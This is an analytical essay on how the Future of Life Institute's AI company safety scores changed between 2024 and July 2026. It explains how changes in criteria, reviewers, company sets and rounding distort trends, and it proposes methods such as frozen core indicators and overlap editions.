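| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
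| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| **Average of all rated companies** | **1.25** | **1.40** | **1.56** | **1.27** |
| **Average of the original six** | **1.25** | **1.57** | **1.74** | **1.63** |

By July 2026, the average score of all rated companies was almost exactly back where it started, but the original six still averaged 0.38 above their first result. Every company FLI has added scored below the average of the others when it joined, so each one pulled the average down. FLI doesn't publish an average, but a journalist might calculate one.

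Between December 2025 and July 2026, the average score of all rated companies fell by 0.28. The scores of the eight companies in both editions fell by 0.16 on average, and adding Mistral accounts for the other 0.12.

The original six companies' rise from 1.25 to 1.57 after the first edition is the least reliable change in the table, because FLI replaced 42 indicators with 33 at the same time. Reviewers also had more to read. The 2024 grading sheets took up 30 pages for six companies, according to the report's contents page, and the July 2025 sheets took up 64 pages for seven. OpenAI gained 0.78 in those seven months, more than any company has gained since. Some of that may reflect real improvement, but nobody outside FLI can say how much. The series is much more reliable from July 2025 onwards.

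In December 2025 FLI removed two indicators based on one-off tests of models, one by the UK's AI Security Institute and one by Cisco, because nobody could repeat the tests on the newest models. It replaced them with a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It also added three indicators on whether companies had signed certain public commitments. One of these was a statement FLI itself had issued in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with FLI's policy, which an earlier edition did not measure.

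FLI moved its lobbying indicator from the governance domain to the information sharing domain. If reviewers weight every indicator in a domain equally, lobbying went from a fifth of one domain to a tenth of the other, which halved its share of the overall score.

Moving lobbying out of the governance domain explains at most a minor part of Anthropic's fall from A- to B- in that domain in the same edition. FLI described Anthropic as relatively supportive of safety legislation, so the move may have lowered its grade. But even if Anthropic had earned a 4.0 for lobbying, its other four governance indicators must have averaged at least 3.6 to produce an A-, so its grade without lobbying would have been a B+ or higher. The rest of the fall must have come from changes in evidence, reviewers or weights.

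Z.ai's score rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65 in December 2025, while the scores of the other five returning companies rose by 0.11 on average. That July, FLI had warned that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Chinese companies. In December it gave reviewers a section on Chinese regulation for each relevant domain, and a Chinese researcher, Yi Zeng, joined the panel. These changes were reasonable improvements and probably explain part of the extra rise, but someone who read only the scores would conclude that the two companies had suddenly become much safer. The changes can't explain why both scores fell in July 2026, because FLI kept the background sections and Zeng was still on the panel.

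Panelists Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur have graded every edition. FLI's July 2026 report describes the panel as largely unchanged and welcomes Robert Trager as its new member. Comparing the report's list of panelists with the earlier one shows that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman had left.

Such changes can matter more than they appear to. If four people grade every domain and a rater replaces two of them with people who tend to grade one step (0.3) lower, every company's score would fall by 0.15, five times as much as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

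### What OpenAI's fall to a C means

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28. FLI gives each letter a number, with C at 2.0, C+ at 2.3 and B- at 2.7, but its published key doesn't cover scores in between. All 30 overall grades in the four editions fit a rule of rounding down to the nearest letter.

Rounding to the nearest letter would have kept OpenAI at a C+. In the July 2026 edition, it would also have raised Anthropic's grade to a B-, Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's to a D, and xAI's and DeepSeek's to a D-. Neither method is wrong, but the choice affects six of the nine grades, so FLI should state its rule beside the table.

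The trend symbols in FLI's table track changes in letter grades. OpenAI has a downward arrow after its score fell by 0.03, while Alibaba Cloud and Google DeepMind have none, although their scores fell by 0.11 and 0.07. A reader looking at the arrows would think only OpenAI had got worse. Letter grades can also hide large differences between companies, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C although their scores are 0.27 apart.

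OpenAI could have lost its C+ because of the new criteria, without any change in its conduct. In July 2026, FLI added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on major safety incidents and one on military work, bringing the total to nine. With equal weights, this changes the overall score by 2 × (average mark on the new indicators − average mark on the old ones) ÷ 9 ÷ 6. OpenAI would have lost 0.02, enough to drop below a C+, if it had scored about half a grade point lower on the two new indicators than on the other seven.

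The letter change by itself is therefore no evidence that OpenAI became less safe. OpenAI's domain grades are more informative. Its grades for risk assessment, governance and information sharing fell, its grades for current harms and existential safety rose, and its grade for safety frameworks stayed the same. Overall, the changes reviewers saw almost cancelled out.

### Which falls the new indicators can't explain

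By the same formula, with equal weights, the two new indicators could move any company's overall score by no more than about 0.15, because marks on the old and new indicators can differ by at most 4 points. xAI's score fell by 0.52, DeepSeek's by 0.55 and Z.ai's by 0.24. Reviewers choose their own weights, so the true limit may be higher, but the new indicators are unlikely to explain falls of this size.

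The other five domains provide a second check because their lists of indicators did not change between the two editions. The table below converts the published letter grades in those domains to numbers and averages them.

| Company | Change in overall score | Change in the five unchanged domains | Current harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.01 | −0.02 | C+ to B- |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | −0.20 | C- to C |
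| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | +0.08 | C to C |
| Meta | +0.22 | +0.32 | D+ to D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | −0.11 | −0.24 | D+ to C- |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | −0.60 | D to C- |
| xAI | −0.52 | −0.52 | F to F |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | −0.60 | D+ to D- |

These figures are rough because each letter covers a range of scores and an F covers everything below 0.7, so differences of about 0.1 in the middle column mean little. Google DeepMind's letters suggest a small gain in the five domains, but its overall score fell and its current harms grade stayed the same.

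The larger changes are meaningful. Most of the marks that Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek lost were in domains where FLI asked about the same things as before, so their conduct, the evidence about it or the reviewers' standards had changed. Meta did better in those five domains than its overall score suggests. Its current harms grade fell in the edition that added safety incidents and military work to the criteria, when the main benchmark sets also had no results for its flagship model. The five domains are therefore a better guide than the overall score to whether Meta's own practices improved.

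FLI has the domain scores behind the letter grades, so it could have published exact figures for this comparison. It printed domain scores in July 2025, at least for risk assessment, where Anthropic scored 2.5 and OpenAI 2.2. Printing them in every edition would add one row to each table.

### Freezing part of the index

A rater can make editions easy to compare by freezing a core of indicators for several editions and publishing a score for the core beside the full score. FLI almost has such a core already. By its lists, 31 indicators have appeared in every edition since July 2025, counting the lobbying indicator that it moved and renamed. FLI wrote in its December 2025 report that it kept 32 of 34 indicators, but the July 2025 report lists 33, of which FLI dropped two. A published list of every indicator and the editions in which it appeared would prevent such discrepancies.

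An indicator belongs in the core only if someone can measure it again on next year's models, which rules out one-off tests like the two that FLI removed. Benchmarks can also become too easy. Alibaba's score of 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety leaves it almost no room to improve. A core made up mainly of tests that every developer passes will make the industry look safe even as new risks grow in areas it doesn't measure.

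A rater should therefore publish both the core score, which shows whether companies have improved on the same questions, and the full score, which shows how they are doing on the questions that matter now. The rater could replace a few core indicators every two years, on a date announced in advance, so that it can't drop an indicator just because a favoured company has begun to fail it.

FLI's reviewers grade whole domains, so they would need to give a core grade separately. FLI can't calculate one afterwards by deleting the new indicators.

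### Grading old evidence again

Back-scoring means applying new criteria to old evidence. It suits SaferAI best, because a framework from 2024 is still the same document. If SaferAI added a criterion, it would need only twelve more scores to cover all the earlier frameworks.

FLI could have applied its two new indicators to the December 2025 edition with modest effort. That edition covered eight companies, so staff would have had to write 16 entries using evidence up to its cut-off date, 8 November 2025. Military contracts and most major incidents have dates, so staff could have told which ones fell before the cut-off. Reviewers would then have regraded current harms for December and seen how much the new indicators changed the grades.

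Hindsight is the main danger. A reviewer who knows about the Minab school strike of February 2026 will find it hard to judge Anthropic's military work as it looked in November 2025. The rater can reduce the problem by giving reviewers only the old file, but they will still know about later events.

Evaluators may also have collected the old evidence to answer different questions. In 2024, companies wrote their reports for Stanford's researchers around that year's indicators. If the researchers scored those reports on the 2025 indicators, a company would get no credit for information it hadn't been asked to provide. The back-scored 2024 results would be too low, and the fall in transparency since then would look smaller than it was.

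An overlap edition avoids both problems. The rater grades the new evidence twice, once under the old criteria and once under the new, and the difference between the two grades is the effect of the criteria. This is only necessary in domains where the criteria have changed. In July 2026 each reviewer of current harms would have given eight more grades, one for each returning company. Reviewers should grade the old indicators before they see the evidence for the new ones, since a reviewer who has already read about a company's military contracts can't easily ignore them.

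An overlap would have taken much more work for Stanford's index. Scoring all nine returning companies on the old list would have required up to 900 more scores, though the researchers could have skipped the indicators they had left unchanged. They could also have scored the companies on a random sample of 30 old indicators, for 270 scores, and estimated the effect from those.

A rater that scores one edition under both the old and new criteria can join the two series together. Suppose a company scored 60 in the first edition. In the second, it scored 63 under the old criteria and 45 under the new ones. In the third, it scored 50 under the new criteria. The company improved by 3 points under the old criteria and then by 5 under the new ones, and the drop from 63 to 45 comes from the rater's change of criteria.

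### Companies, reviewers and breaks in the series

Raters who publish an average score should calculate it for the same set of companies in every edition. They can also publish one for the full set. FLI's original six companies would work for now. Eventually some of them will leave the index, and the rater can then compare each pair of consecutive editions using only the companies in both.

Reviewers are harder to hold constant. Yoshua Bengio left FLI's panel after the first edition because of competing commitments, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh because of a family emergency. FLI could still publish how the returning reviewers' average grade changed in each domain. To keep individual grades private, it could limit this to domains with at least three returning reviewers, the minimum number of reviewers it set for a domain score in December 2025.

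New reviewers could also grade two or three companies' files from the previous edition before starting on the new ones. If a newcomer consistently graded the old files one step lower than the panel did, FLI would know before publication. It shouldn't correct the newcomer's grades, since the newcomer may be right, but it could report the difference.

Emissions accounting has a tested rule for deciding when to recalculate old figures. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a company picks a base year to compare later years against. It recalculates the base year when it buys or sells operations, changes its calculation method or discovers an error, provided the effect is significant. It doesn't recalculate for growth or decline in its existing operations. The company decides in advance what counts as significant and applies the same policy whether a change helps or hurts it.

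A safety rater could copy this almost directly. It would recalculate earlier grades when changing its criteria or company boundary, or correcting a mistake, moved them by more than, say, 0.1 points. If it switched from rating Google DeepMind to rating Google, it would calculate what Google would have scored in earlier editions. It would not recalculate when a company released more models or signed more contracts, since that is the conduct it is trying to measure.

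Recalculated grades can do harm if they replace the originals. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, the finance researchers Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared copies of the same historical data from different dates and found that the data provider Refinitiv had changed its past ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct on a large scale. In the rewritten data, companies with higher scores had better stock returns, but the researchers found no such link in the original data.

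An investor who bought shares using the original scores could not have earned the returns that the rewritten scores implied. Rewriting safety ratings could mislead people in the same way. If FLI lowered Anthropic's 2025 grades because of what it learned in 2026, someone might later wrongly conclude that FLI's original grades had predicted Anthropic's problems.

A rater should keep every grade as first published and put recalculated grades in a separate column with the date and reason. If it can't recalculate, it should mark a break in the series, for example with a vertical line on the chart and the words "new criteria, not comparable", and leave out trend arrows for that edition. For FLI, the line belongs between the December 2024 and July 2025 editions.

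### Splitting one change into four causes

An invented example shows how the remedies fit together. A rater's first edition covers four companies, and their average score is 2.00. The second edition has new criteria, some new reviewers and a fifth company, and its average is 1.64. The rater also grades the second edition's evidence under the old criteria and keeps separate averages for the returning reviewers, whose scores in the first edition also averaged 2.00.

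| What the rater averages | Average | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, as published | 2.00 | – | – |
| New evidence, four companies, returning reviewers, old criteria | 2.05 | +0.05 | Conduct |
| New evidence, four companies, whole panel, old criteria | 1.95 | −0.10 | Reviewers |
| New evidence, four companies, whole panel, new criteria | 1.80 | −0.15 | Criteria |
| Second edition, as published, with a fifth company scoring 1.00 | 1.64 | −0.16 | Company set |

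The published average fell by 0.36 even though the four companies' conduct improved slightly, so someone who saw only the two published averages would think conduct had worsened.

The split between reviewers and criteria depends on which the rater changes first in the calculation. Suppose the returning reviewers averaged 1.92 under the new criteria. Changing the criteria first would then give an effect of 1.92 − 2.05, or −0.13, for criteria and 1.80 − 1.92, or −0.12, for reviewers. The total is the same in either order. The simplest solution is to average the results from the two orders, which gives −0.14 for criteria and −0.11 for reviewers.

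The conduct row also reflects factors other than conduct. A company may have behaved the same way but disclosed more, or the rater's staff may have searched more thoroughly. Returning reviewers can also become stricter as they see what the best companies can do. A rater can test for this by adding a few old files, with the dates removed, to the new batch and checking whether the reviewers give them the same grades as before.
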